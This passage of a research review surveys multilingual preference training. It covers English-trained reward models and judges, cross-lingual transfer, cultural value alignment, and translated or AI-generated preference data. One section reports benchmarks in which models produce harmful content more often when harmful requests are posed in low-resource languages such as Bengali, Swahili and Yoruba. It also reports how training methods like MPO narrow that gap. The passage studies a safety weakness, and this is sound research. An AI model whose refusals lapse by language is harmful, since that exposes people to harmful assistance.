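Nvidia's English-trained judge scores less than one point below its multilingual one across the 23 languages, and slightly above it on the Indonesian test. But an English-trained judge's good multilingual scores don't necessarily come from that training. R3's English training raised Qwen3-14B's English accuracy by 1.3 points but didn't improve its accuracy in the other languages, which it could already judge well.

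The top scores have also risen since 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo led with 83.5% across the 23 languages. Zhang and colleagues report 90.8% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, and 88.2% for a Skywork reward model whose preference training was entirely in English.

M-RewardBench takes its correct answers from the English original. If Hindi speakers would choose the other answer, a model that agrees with them loses a point. *Lost in Translation* (2026) points out that the benchmark also has no low-resource languages, and adds Bengali and Kazakh for its own test of judges that handle images.

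IndoPref avoids the first problem because people evaluated Indonesian answers, and no judge in Anugraha and colleagues' comparison got more than about 74% right on it. The 15-point gap with English may exist because many of IndoPref's answers are close in quality, and people often disagree about close pairs. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so 74% may be near the maximum. Measuring how much accuracy is lost in Indonesian, if any, would require an English test built in the same way.

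### Tuning with an English-trained reward model

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the Skywork reward model is good enough for training. They translated 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Two small multilingual models, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B, each generated 64 answers to every prompt. The team scored the answers with the reward model and paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with one that scored well below average. They then used DPO to tune each model on the pairs made from its own answers.

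With Qwen3.6 as the judge, the tuned EuroLLM beat the original in all seven languages, including English, with win rates from 53.8% in Danish to 58.4% in Dutch. The tuned aya-3B won 55.5% to 66.3% of the time. A second AI judge gave less favorable results, with the tuned aya-3B slightly below 50% in Danish and English. In separate runs, EuroLLM also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh.

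For EuroLLM, the team also compared tuning on English pairs alone with tuning on pairs in the language tested. The table shows the change in average scores on tests of reading, knowledge, reasoning and grammar.

| Test language | English pairs | Pairs in the test language |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| German | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Spanish | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| French | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Italian | −0.7 | +3.6 |
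| Dutch | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Preference pairs in the test language did better on average than English pairs (0.9 points against 0.4), but without Italian, English pairs did better (0.6 against 0.3). The Italian score combines only three datasets, so this experiment gives no clear reason to prefer either kind of data.

The study covers only European languages written in the Latin alphabet, and no people judged the answers. Its results are encouraging for Danish but may not carry over to Telugu.

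Anugraha and colleagues covered more languages, tuning a larger Qwen model on multilingual prompts. English still benefited more when mR3 chose between answers. The model's win rate against GPT-4.1 mini rose from 49.1% to 57.3% in English and from 39.1% to 45.2% across 23 languages, so the gap grew from 10 points to about 12. When the choices came from Nvidia's multilingual judge, which learned from the human choices in HelpSteer3-Preference, the win rates were 56.2% and 47.0%, and the gap shrank slightly to about 9 points.

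### Training with checkable answers

*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) is a large study of reinforcement learning in 11 languages, with nine models of up to 8 billion parameters. The models were trained to reason, and were rewarded mainly for checkable answers to puzzles and sums, with smaller bonuses for a correct solution's format and for reasoning in the requested language. Because these rewards are not based on human preferences, the results are not evidence about preferences.

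The study still helps show where transfer weakens. The table gives the models' gains, in percentage points, on the kinds of task they were trained on.

| Test language | Gain from training in English | Gain from training in the test language | English gain as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 21.8 | 25.6 | 85% |
| Bengali | 22.7 | 30.7 | 74% |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 31.2 | 61% |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 32.2 | 54% |

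Preference training in English helped in every language tested, but it achieved only about half of the possible gain in Swahili. Some combinations of model and training language caused large losses in other languages, so an average across languages can hide a decline in one of them.

Preferences could transfer between languages better or worse than math and reasoning skills do. They could transfer worse because a correct sum is correct in every language, while a reply that is polite in one language may not be polite in another. They could transfer better because a model may need less knowledge of Swahili to answer in a clear format than to solve a logic puzzle.

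### Refusing harmful requests

Developers train models to refuse requests for help with violence, fraud and other harms, partly by using preference data. These refusals carry over only partially to other languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

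Recent tests still find a safety gap between English and other languages in small models. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English, but 35 unsafe answers out of 375 (9.3%) to the same prompts in five other languages. Rates ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. Software labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones.

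Further training can narrow the gap. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, translated 100 English safety comparisons into six languages, then trained models to favour safe answers in those languages as strongly as they already did in English. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse before and after training.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after | Gemma 2 9B before | Gemma 2 9B after |
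|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Chinese | 20.3% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Arabic | 16.8% | 1.9% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Korean | 52.4% | 4.8% | 14.6% | 7.0% |
| Swahili | 37.8% | 10.8% | 14.6% | 7.9% |
| Bengali | **49.5%** | **12.4%** | **20.3%** | **16.5%** |

The gap between Bengali and English fell from 35 percentage points to 10 for Llama, but only from 18 to 16 for Gemma. The method also mattered. Ordinary DPO on the same comparisons cut Llama's rate in English from 14.6% to 6.4% but left its rate in Swahili almost unchanged at 37.1%.

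Llama's English rate is 0% in one study and 14.6% in the other, so it depends heavily on the prompts and scoring. Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as safe only if it was a meaningful refusal. This exaggerates the danger, because a confused, irrelevant reply in Swahili counts as a failure.

Counting every answer without harmful help as non-harmful, even a confused one, can make a model look too safe. *Disentangling Language Effects* counts answers this way. By that measure, the four small models it tested were safer in the lower-resource languages, where 52.7% of answers were harmful, compared with 64.3% in English. But the models often hadn't understood the request. Real refusals made up 70.1% of their non-harmful answers in English, compared with 23% to 61% in six other languages. Larger models mostly did refuse in every language tested.

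Government AI safety institutes avoided some of these problems by having people review the answers. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, including Telugu and Swahili. Safety in the other languages was generally within 10% to 15% of the English level. English wasn't always the safest. On privacy, its rate of acceptable answers was about 8 points below that of the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other. The human reviewers disagreed with an AI judge on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, so small differences in automated tests may not be real.

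*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports a much larger gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% to 55% in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. This evidence is weak because the test used only 14 prompts per language, and the English prompts were worded differently from the rest. The scoring also relied on English phrases such as "I can't", so it could miss a refusal written in Hausa.

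The gap may have nearly closed for the best models in major languages. According to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model gave harmless answers to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, none of which is a low-resource language.

### Local norms

Preference training in English seems to transfer best where people everywhere want much the same thing, such as an answer that addresses the question, is clearly formatted and doesn't help someone commit murder. Most of the tests cover little else. Dang and colleagues used prompts from a set whose creators avoided references to particular cultures or places, and Gureja and colleagues removed concepts specific to English. These choices make translated tests fairer, but they also exclude many questions on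 which speakers of different languages might disagree.

Tests written for a particular region give different results. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models as safety filters, which sort text into harmful and harmless, in English and seven languages spoken in Southeast Asia. One set of prompts came from existing English tests, and another concerned things people should not do in each country. The table shows GPT-4o's scores, where 100 is perfect.

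| Prompts | English | Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| From general English tests | 94.9 | 92.3 |
| About local prohibitions | 65.2 | 59.7 |

GPT-4o's score fell only 3 to 6 points when the prompts changed language, but about 30 points when they switched to local prohibitions, even in English. The set on local prohibitions also contains more borderline cases, which lowers the scores somewhat. GPT-4o scored above 98 on a third set, in which native speakers wrote clearly safe or unsafe prompts about their own cultures, so local topics aren't always difficult. The difficult cases seem to be those on which local people themselves disagree. Thai annotators, for example, disagreed about whether criticism of the royal family was acceptable.

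Models do sometimes adjust their style to the language. Reviewers in the government tests found that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoided a direct no, which would be impolite. The Decoder reports an Anthropic study in which Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and was more rigorous in English and Russian. These differences don't necessarily come from preference data. Only Hindi speakers' own choices between answers could show whether they want the extra warmth.

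## Whose norms do models learn from this data?

When speakers of different languages disagree about what makes a good answer, preference tuning favours the view more common in the comparisons. This gives English-speaking annotators a potentially large influence on how models behave everywhere. But in controlled experiments, the values that models express have also depended on the candidate responses, the example answers and the pretrained model, and standard preference data has sometimes had little effect on them.

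### How pooling favours the majority

Suppose 90% of comparisons come from a group that prefers answer A 80% of the time, and 10% come from a group that prefers it 20% of the time. The pooled preference for A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. If the developer weighted the two groups equally, it would be 50%.

A reward model that can't distinguish the groups learns to predict the pooled 74% preference for A, and preference tuning can then produce a model that gives A almost every time. DPO has a setting, β, that limits how far the tuned model moves from the starting model. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and training reaches its theoretical optimum, the tuned model's odds of giving A are the pooled odds raised to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, a common choice, odds of 74 to 26 become about 35,000 to 1.

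| Share of comparisons from the group that prefers B | Pooled preference for A | Tuned model gives A (β = 1) | Tuned model gives A (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 74% | Over 99.9% |
| 25% | 65% | 65% | 99.8% |
| 40% | 56% | 56% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With β at 0.1, raising the second group's share from 10% to 40% would therefore change few of the answers users see. Training usually stops short of the optimum, so the effect is weaker in practice. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the extreme case, called "preference collapse", in which training disregards the minority's preferences.

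Equal weights don't guarantee a compromise either. At 50%, the comparisons push the model in neither direction, so it keeps its earlier tendency. González Barman and colleagues argue that annotators with strong, differing views can together produce balanced answers, even if no single annotator is balanced. In this example, that works only if the starting model was already balanced.

The calculation doesn't apply if the prompt reveals which group is judging. A reward model's score depends on the prompt, including its language. If one group writes in English and the other in Tagalog, the model can learn that A wins 80% of the time in English and 20% in Tagalog, whatever each language's share of the data.

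A reward model needs enough examples in each language to learn separate preferences. A hundred Tagalog comparisons of the same two answers would show fairly reliably which one most Tagalog speakers prefer. But HelpSteer3-Preference has only about 194 comparisons in Vietnamese, spread across many topics. If hardly any of them concern family quarrels, a reward model will probably apply the preferences it learned from English to that topic.

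Language also doesn't distinguish between people who share it, so a reward model given only PRISM's English text often can't tell a Kenyan's choice from an American's.

### Do different annotators produce different models?

Ali and colleagues tested directly whether the choice of annotators changes a model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. The team then used DPO to tune seven models on ratings from one group at a time, with the same number of ratings from each.

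| Groups compared | Quality tested | Difference between the tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Emotional awareness | 5.0 points in favour of liberal ratings |
| White and Black | Emotional awareness | 4.7 points in favour of White ratings |
| Female and male | Toxicity | 3.4 points in favour of female ratings |

This is causal evidence that annotators' backgrounds can affect a model, because the training was otherwise the same. But each person rated only five of the 1,761 prompt-answer pairs, so the groups may have judged somewhat different answers. The groups differ in gender, politics and ethnicity, not language, and members of the same group often disagreed.

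Ali and colleagues also found that keeping every rating when raters disagreed reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote, which discards the minority's ratings before training starts.

### Dialects and opinions before and after training

Ryan and colleagues also tested whether chatbot training helps some English speakers more than others. They used transcripts of American, Indian and Nigerian speakers playing a guessing game in which one player describes a secret word without saying any forbidden words. They cut each transcript just before the correct guess and asked the model for the word.

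Before any chatbot training, models based on Llama 2 correctly guessed about 5% of the words and those based on Mistral about 8%. Accuracy differed between dialects by only about one percentage point. After training, the gap was as large as 17.1 points. The table shows the improvement in Mistral's accuracy, in percentage points, from training on example answers.

| Resulting model | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
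|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

Training on example answers improved the model for speakers of all three dialects, but most for Americans. Preference tuning then changed the scores much less. It significantly improved the American score when Mistral SFT was tuned into Zephyr, but made no significant difference when OpenChat was tuned into Starling. The gap between dialects therefore came mainly from the example answers rather than the preference comparisons.

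A model that almost always fails cannot show a large gap between American and Indian English, so training may have revealed the model's existing weakness in Indian English. The pretraining text may have contained more American than Indian conversation.

For opinions, the team used 245 international survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. They compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much closer the model was to American opinion than to opinion in each of three other countries. A negative number means it was closer to the other country.

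| Other country | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other chatbots changed similarly. Every model was closer to Nigerian than to American opinion before training, and closer to American opinion afterwards. Agreement with Germany and Australia relative to the United States did not change significantly, so the models moved towards the opinions of several rich Western countries, not only the United States.

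Ryan and colleagues tested finished models instead of training their own, so their results don't show that American annotators caused the shift. Tülu, Zephyr and Starling learned from GPT-4's choices, not people's. Llama 2 Chat learned from human choices, but Meta didn't release the version trained on example answers but not yet on comparisons, so researchers can't separate the effects of the two stages. The study leaves causal tests to future work.

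The same study also tested Starling's reward model on 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, with 181 countries filled in as answers. The model rated 99.4% of other countries less favourably than the United States. Its ranking correlated closely with Americans' opinions of other countries in Gallup polls (0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023).

But Starling, the language model tuned with this reward model, did not reproduce its ranking of countries. Starling ranked them much as the other Mistral-based models did, including the untuned one. Ryan and colleagues suggest that prompts about countries seldom came up during tuning, so the reward model's preferences among them had little effect. A biased reward model therefore doesn't always produce an equally biased chatbot, and a developer has to test both.

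### Answers that annotators never see

The limited choice of candidate responses can also hide annotators' values. If someone writes that they are struggling with a loss and every candidate response is secular, an annotator who would prefer a mention of faith still has to choose a secular reply.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a large test of how often this happens. Before collecting the Community Alignment dataset, Meta's researchers had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing. Professional translators put the prompts and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

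Participants chose between four answers to each prompt. The researchers had selected two to express opposite values and one to be balanced, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. Most of the prompts concerned one of two contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of people's beliefs in many countries:

- secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change, against traditional values, which emphasise religion and custom
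- self-expression values, which emphasise personal autonomy, against survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security

The researchers scored each choice as 1 for a secular or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival one, then averaged each person's scores. In every country, most people were near the middle, but there were many with every combination of values.

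The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English and used GPT-4o to judge which values the answers expressed. Almost all the models had average scores on the secular and self-expression side. The models matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

The 41% figure is the share of people who, on both contrasts, scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on that contrast. It is not the share of answers that people liked. The other 59% made more traditional or more security-minded choices than every model tested.

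The 41% may exaggerate the mismatch. The main analysis left out every case where a participant chose the ordinary Llama answer, although that choice suggests the participant was satisfied with a typical model's reply. GPT-4o also compared each model's answer with a balanced one, so even a slight secular lean could count as fully secular.

The models' values also depended on language. In French, Italian and Portuguese, they leaned the same way as in English, but less strongly. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers. The study doesn't explain why the Hindi answers differ, but Hindi pretraining text is one plausible reason.

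Developers usually generate candidate responses by having a model answer the same prompt several times with some randomness. Meta's researchers instead asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The table shows how often a set of four contained at least one answer of each kind.

| Candidate responses | Traditional | Survival |
|---|---|---|
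| Four separate answers | 15% | 30% |
| Four deliberately varied answers | 60% | 53% |

If every separate answer had the same chance of being traditional, a 15% rate per set would mean that about one answer in 25 was traditional. An annotator would then need to see about 23 separate answers to have a 60% chance of finding one, compared with four answers when the model is asked for variety.

The researchers then tested whether the candidate responses affect what a model can learn. They kept PRISM's prompts, changed only the responses, and had GPT-4o play an annotator who always favoured one value, such as tradition. Tuning barely changed Llama's values when the responses were generated separately, even if they came from PRISM's original 21 models. When the responses were deliberately varied, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value better than the untuned model about 70% to 90% of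 the time.

This is causal evidence that similar candidate responses can prevent a model from learning what annotators want. Human choices would probably produce smaller gains, because real annotators are less consistent than GPT-4o was in this test. Still, recruiting more Indian or Nigerian annotators to judge the usual candidates would reveal little about preferences that those candidates don't cover.

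### Example answers and pretraining

Training on example answers can set a model's opinions before preference tuning begins. For *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models in stages and tested them with 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training it on Alpaca, a machine-written set of instructions and answers, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. About 72% of the WildChat examples about immigration were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

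Preference tuning on UltraFeedback, whose preference labels come from GPT-4, usually changed opinions less. The table shows the change in supportive answers, in percentage points, for three tuning methods. PPO is the reinforcement learning method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and SimPO is a simpler variant of DPO.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
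| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which is hard to reconcile with SimPO's 27-point shift on climate change. They also tuned models on HH-RLHF, whose comparisons come from people, and found that opinions stayed mostly stable.

This is probably because the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same position and differ in length, tone or style. Bhatia and colleagues therefore made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a view and the other opposed it. When DPO training always favoured the supportive answer, support for immigration rose by 53 points in the small Llama model. SimPO raised it by 15 points, and PPO at its normal setting hardly changed it.

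These experiments show that preference comparisons can change a model's values if the two answers express different values and the training method allows a large change. Annotators who choose the better-formatted of two neutral answers about immigration have little influence on a model's politics, wherever they live.

Pretraining also affects which answers a reward model scores highly, because developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same comparisons. When researchers asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

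The difference also appeared across ten reward models and 54 versions of such questions. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", relatively high. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma differed in the same way before they were trained on comparisons.

To test the cause, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. The gap shrank as they added comparisons, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

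By comparison, HelpSteer3-Preference has 8,063 comparisons in all its non-English languages combined. The 100,000 figure comes from small models and one contrast in values, so it is not a general threshold. But it suggests that a few hundred comparisons in a language may not outweigh what a model learned about values in pretraining.

Chatbot training can be a narrower influence than pretraining. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, recorded small models' internal activity as they processed answers that PRISM's participants had chosen or rejected. In pretrained models, average activity differed clearly between chosen and rejected answers. After chatbot training, this difference was much smaller or absent, while the same difference measured on standard preference datasets had grown. Training on conventional preferences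 may therefore weaken distinctions the pretrained model could already represent and that matter to other people.

### Instructions and written principles

Some of InstructGPT's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi, so if models absorb their annotators' norms, it should have learned some norms from both countries. Comparing its answers with opinion surveys from the Philippines and Bangladesh would test this, but the effect is probably weak because OpenAI screened the annotators and most of the prompts were in English.

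OpenAI also decided what counted as a better answer. During training, it told annotators to put helpfulness first, even when a request might be harmful, but in the final evaluation it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same person could therefore choose different answers in training and evaluation without changing their mind.

Written principles can reduce annotators' influence further. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how each company wants its models to behave. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses written principles to criticise and revise its answers, and an AI judge uses them to choose between answers. If the principles favour personal autonomy, that preference could influence answers in every language, even if no annotator shared it.

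Ali and colleagues object that fixed principles bypass human disagreement and may enforce a narrow set of values. But the public can read and criticise a published principle, whereas the preferences of anonymous annotators are hard to inspect.

The evidence that written principles cause cultural bias is weak. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) suggests that Anthropic's principles help explain why Claude's personal advice was more individualist than local survey answers. On a five-point scale, the gap was 0.89 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it was 0.92 points for GPT-5.4, which Anthropic's constitution doesn't govern, and 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

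OpenAI's principles might have a similar effect, or both models might have learned individualism from overlapping pretraining text. To test the effect of principles, researchers would have to train the same model under two different sets of principles and compare the advice the two versions give.

### The language of the prompt and the culture of the user

A user's language changes a model's answers, but it doesn't reliably bring them closer to the values of people who speak that language. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 political and social topics. Each model wrote passages for a position, passages against it and neutral ones. The researchers measured whether the neutral passages were closer to the arguments for or against.

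Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. But this systematic part was only 12% of all variation, and most of the rest came from how the researchers worded the request. The effect of a language also depended on the topic, so a language that moved answers towards one side on democracy could move them the other way on another topic. The pattern matched differences in cultural values between countries no better than chance.

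The 11 models came from nine developers in five countries, yet the prompt's language affected them in similar ways. This is some evidence against explanations that depend on one company's annotators or principles, and overlapping pretraining text might explain the similarity. But all the models received the same translated prompts, and Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a language from the effect of the prompts' wording.

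Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, separated the effect of language from that of nationality. They gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages, with or without stating the user's country. In another version, they asked the models to predict how someone from that country would answer.

The table shows how much closer each version brought the model's answers to people's survey answers, compared with its ordinary answers in English. Closeness is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and a negative change means that the model moved further away.

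| Model | Language only | User's country stated | Prediction about someone from the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | +0.007 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | +0.018 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.012 | +0.038 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | +0.034 |

Changing only the language moved three of the four models slightly away from the speakers' values. Stating the country usually helped a little, and asking for a prediction helped most. These gains are modest, since the English answers were more than 0.3 from the survey answers on average. The distance could never be zero, because no single answer can match a divided population.

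The models have therefore learned more about people's values than their ordinary answers show. GPT-5.4 could predict Jordanian answers much better than it adapted to a Jordanian user. Similarly, in Community Alignment, simply asking the models for variety produced traditional answers that they rarely gave by default. Training on preferences from more countries might teach a model when to use what it has learned, which is a smaller task than teaching it the values themselves.

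Smaller studies report similar results. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, found that the language of a question changes the cultural context a model uses in its answer. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models' moral judgments varied by language but only partly matched cultural patterns among speakers. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared Google's Gemma models with OpenAI's. Models with better Portuguese also matched the values of Portuguese speakers more closely, but results in some other languages were inconsistent.

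Jeripity Venkata asked three models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, from users in ten countries. Two AI judges scored how individualist the advice was. When both the English and local-language prompts stated the user's country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points less individualist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice did not differ significantly between the two.

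These language effects are small, and neither would stay statistically significant after the usual correction for testing three models. In all three, stating the country had a larger effect than the language did. The comparison with surveys is also rough, because it treats people's general attitudes to subjects such as divorce as if they were advice to a particular person.

Telling a model the user's country can also lead it to stereotype. Overall, the models' advice was more individualist than the survey answers, most of all for Nigeria, but for Japan it was less individualist. In the survey, Japanese respondents were relatively accepting of divorce and not very religious. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models had learned an outdated picture of Japan from their training text. Even with an accurate picture, it is debatable whether a model should adapt its advice to a user's country. A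 Japanese woman who asks whether to leave her husband may want advice for her own situation, not the advice most people in Japan would give.

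## Can translation and AI judges replace human preferences in other languages?

Machines can produce preference data in dozens of languages, and models tuned on it often do better on tests of helpfulness, mathematics and safety. But most of this data repeats choices between English texts. AI judges might add knowledge of what speakers of other languages want, though they match those speakers' judgments only moderately well. Language models that simulate real people reproduce broad patterns but often get individuals wrong.

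### Asking for a second helping

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) tested how natural chatbots sound in 47 language varieties. One of its prompts is about how to politely request a second helping at a meal with a friend's family. Suppose a developer has an English comparison on this question and wants one in Tagalog. The sentences below are invented.

| Version | Request |
|---|---|
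| English answer | Could I have a little more, please? It's delicious. |
| Literal translation | Puwede ba akong humingi ng kaunti pa, pakiusap? Masarap ito. |
| What a guest might say | Puwede po bang humingi pa? Ang sarap po! |

The literal translation is understandable, but "pakiusap", a dictionary equivalent of "please", sounds stiff here, which is an example of translationese. The translation also lacks "po", a word that shows respect to older people. A guest who leaves it out when speaking to a friend's grandmother may seem rude. English has no equivalent, so a program translating the original sentence has no cue to add it.

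Suppose the other English answer advised praising the food and waiting for the host to offer more, and an English-speaking annotator preferred the direct request. After translation, the dataset records this as a preference between two Tagalog answers, although no Tagalog speakers were asked. Some would agree with the annotator, and others would rather wait. A good translator could fix the wording, but the dataset still wouldn't show which advice Tagalog speakers prefer.

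### Okapi: ranking answers in English

ChatGPT ranked the answers in the Okapi dataset, according to the project page, *Instruction-tuned Large Language Models in Multiple Languages*. The developers took 52,000 English instructions, generated another 106,000 and had ChatGPT translate them all into 26 languages. Language models then answered some of the instructions. The developers had these instructions and answers translated into English before ChatGPT ranked the answers.

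*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) reports about 42,000 comparisons per language, or roughly 1.1 million in total. That is about 135 times as many as in the non-English part of HelpSteer3-Preference, but people made none of the choices.

Because the judge reads an English translation, it can miss differences that matter in the original language. If two Tagalog answers differ only in the word "po", which marks politeness, both become the same English sentence, and the ranking between them is arbitrary. Stiff wording can also disappear when a program translates it back into ordinary English. These rankings can still teach a model to answer the question and get its facts right.

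### MPO: translated safety comparisons

Translation works better when speakers of different languages prefer the same response, as they usually do when someone asks a chatbot for help with a violent crime. MPO's 100 translated safety comparisons are an example.

Zhao and colleagues first measured how strongly each model favoured safe answers over unsafe ones. They averaged the log probabilities of the tokens (words or parts of words) in each answer, then subtracted the unsafe answer's average from the safe answer's. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 1.58 in English, which means that a typical token in the safe answer was nearly five times as probable as one in the unsafe answer. In Bengali the gap was only 0.04, so the tokens were almost equally probable.

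MPO trains the model to favour safe answers over unsafe ones as strongly in each language as it does in English. It penalises the squared difference between the strength of this preference in English and in the other language, after scaling. A second penalty keeps the model's internal activity on English prompts close to what it was before training. Because English sets the target, training depends less on the quality of the translations.

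The table shows how often Llama failed to refuse harmful requests, averaged over English and five other languages. CPO and ORPO are alternatives to DPO, and all four methods used the same comparisons.

| Training | Failures to refuse |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| CPO | 44.2% |
| DPO | 14.7% |
| ORPO | 11.5% |
| MPO | 6.0% |

With CPO, the translated comparisons made the model less safe, so the training method matters as well as the data. MPO also left the model's general abilities in other languages about the same. But MPO assumes that the English preference is the right target, so it would transfer English preferences just as efficiently for advice about table manners, which vary by culture.

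### Scores from an English-tuned model

A model tuned with DPO can also score answers. The more tuning raised an answer's probability, the better that answer fits the learned preferences. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used these scores to create comparisons in Spanish, Russian, German and French.

They started with a Llama 3 model tuned on UltraFeedback, whose English choices came from GPT-4, and translated 3,000 of its prompts. They then went through these steps twice:

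1. The model wrote ten answers to each prompt in each language.
2. The team combined each answer with the English version of its prompt and an instruction to reply in the other language, then calculated the score with a deduction for length.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a comparison, and the team tuned the model on the results.

The average win rate improved by 12.72%, or by 5.97% after adjusting for answer length, so longer answers may account for about half of the gain.

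To check the labels, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge 100 pairs in each language. The table shows how often different scoring methods agreed with GPT-4o. Random guesses would agree about 50% of the time.

| Scoring method | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt, original answer | 61% | 62% | 67% | 69% |
| Prompt and answer in the same language | 56% | 57% | 54% | 57% |
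| Answer translated into English | 46% | 47% | 46% | 48% |
| Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 62% | 61% | 62% | 63% |

With 100 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the English-prompt method isn't clearly better than the reward model trained on people's votes. Translating the answers into English, much as Okapi did, worked no better than guessing. But a small Llama model did the translating here, and ChatGPT, which Okapi used, may have done it better.

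A deeper problem is that the check used GPT-4o, a later GPT-4 model, to grade labels from a model that GPT-4's choices had shaped. The labels could agree perfectly with GPT-4o and still differ from what Russian speakers prefer.

### CM-Align: agreement with an English answer

*CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) ranks answers in other languages by their similarity to a reliable English answer. A model writes 30 answers to the same question in each language. The English answer that agrees most with the other English ones becomes the reference. In every other language, the answer closest to the reference is labelled as preferred and the furthest as rejected.

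The definition of "closest" depends on the task. For mathematics, software compares the final numbers. For general questions, it represents the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are.

A small Llama model's average mathematics score across ten languages rose from 58.8% to 65.8%. In the five languages that weren't used in training, it rose from 53.3% to 59.4%. This version of the method used the correct solutions during training, so these gains may overstate what agreement with English achieves by itself.

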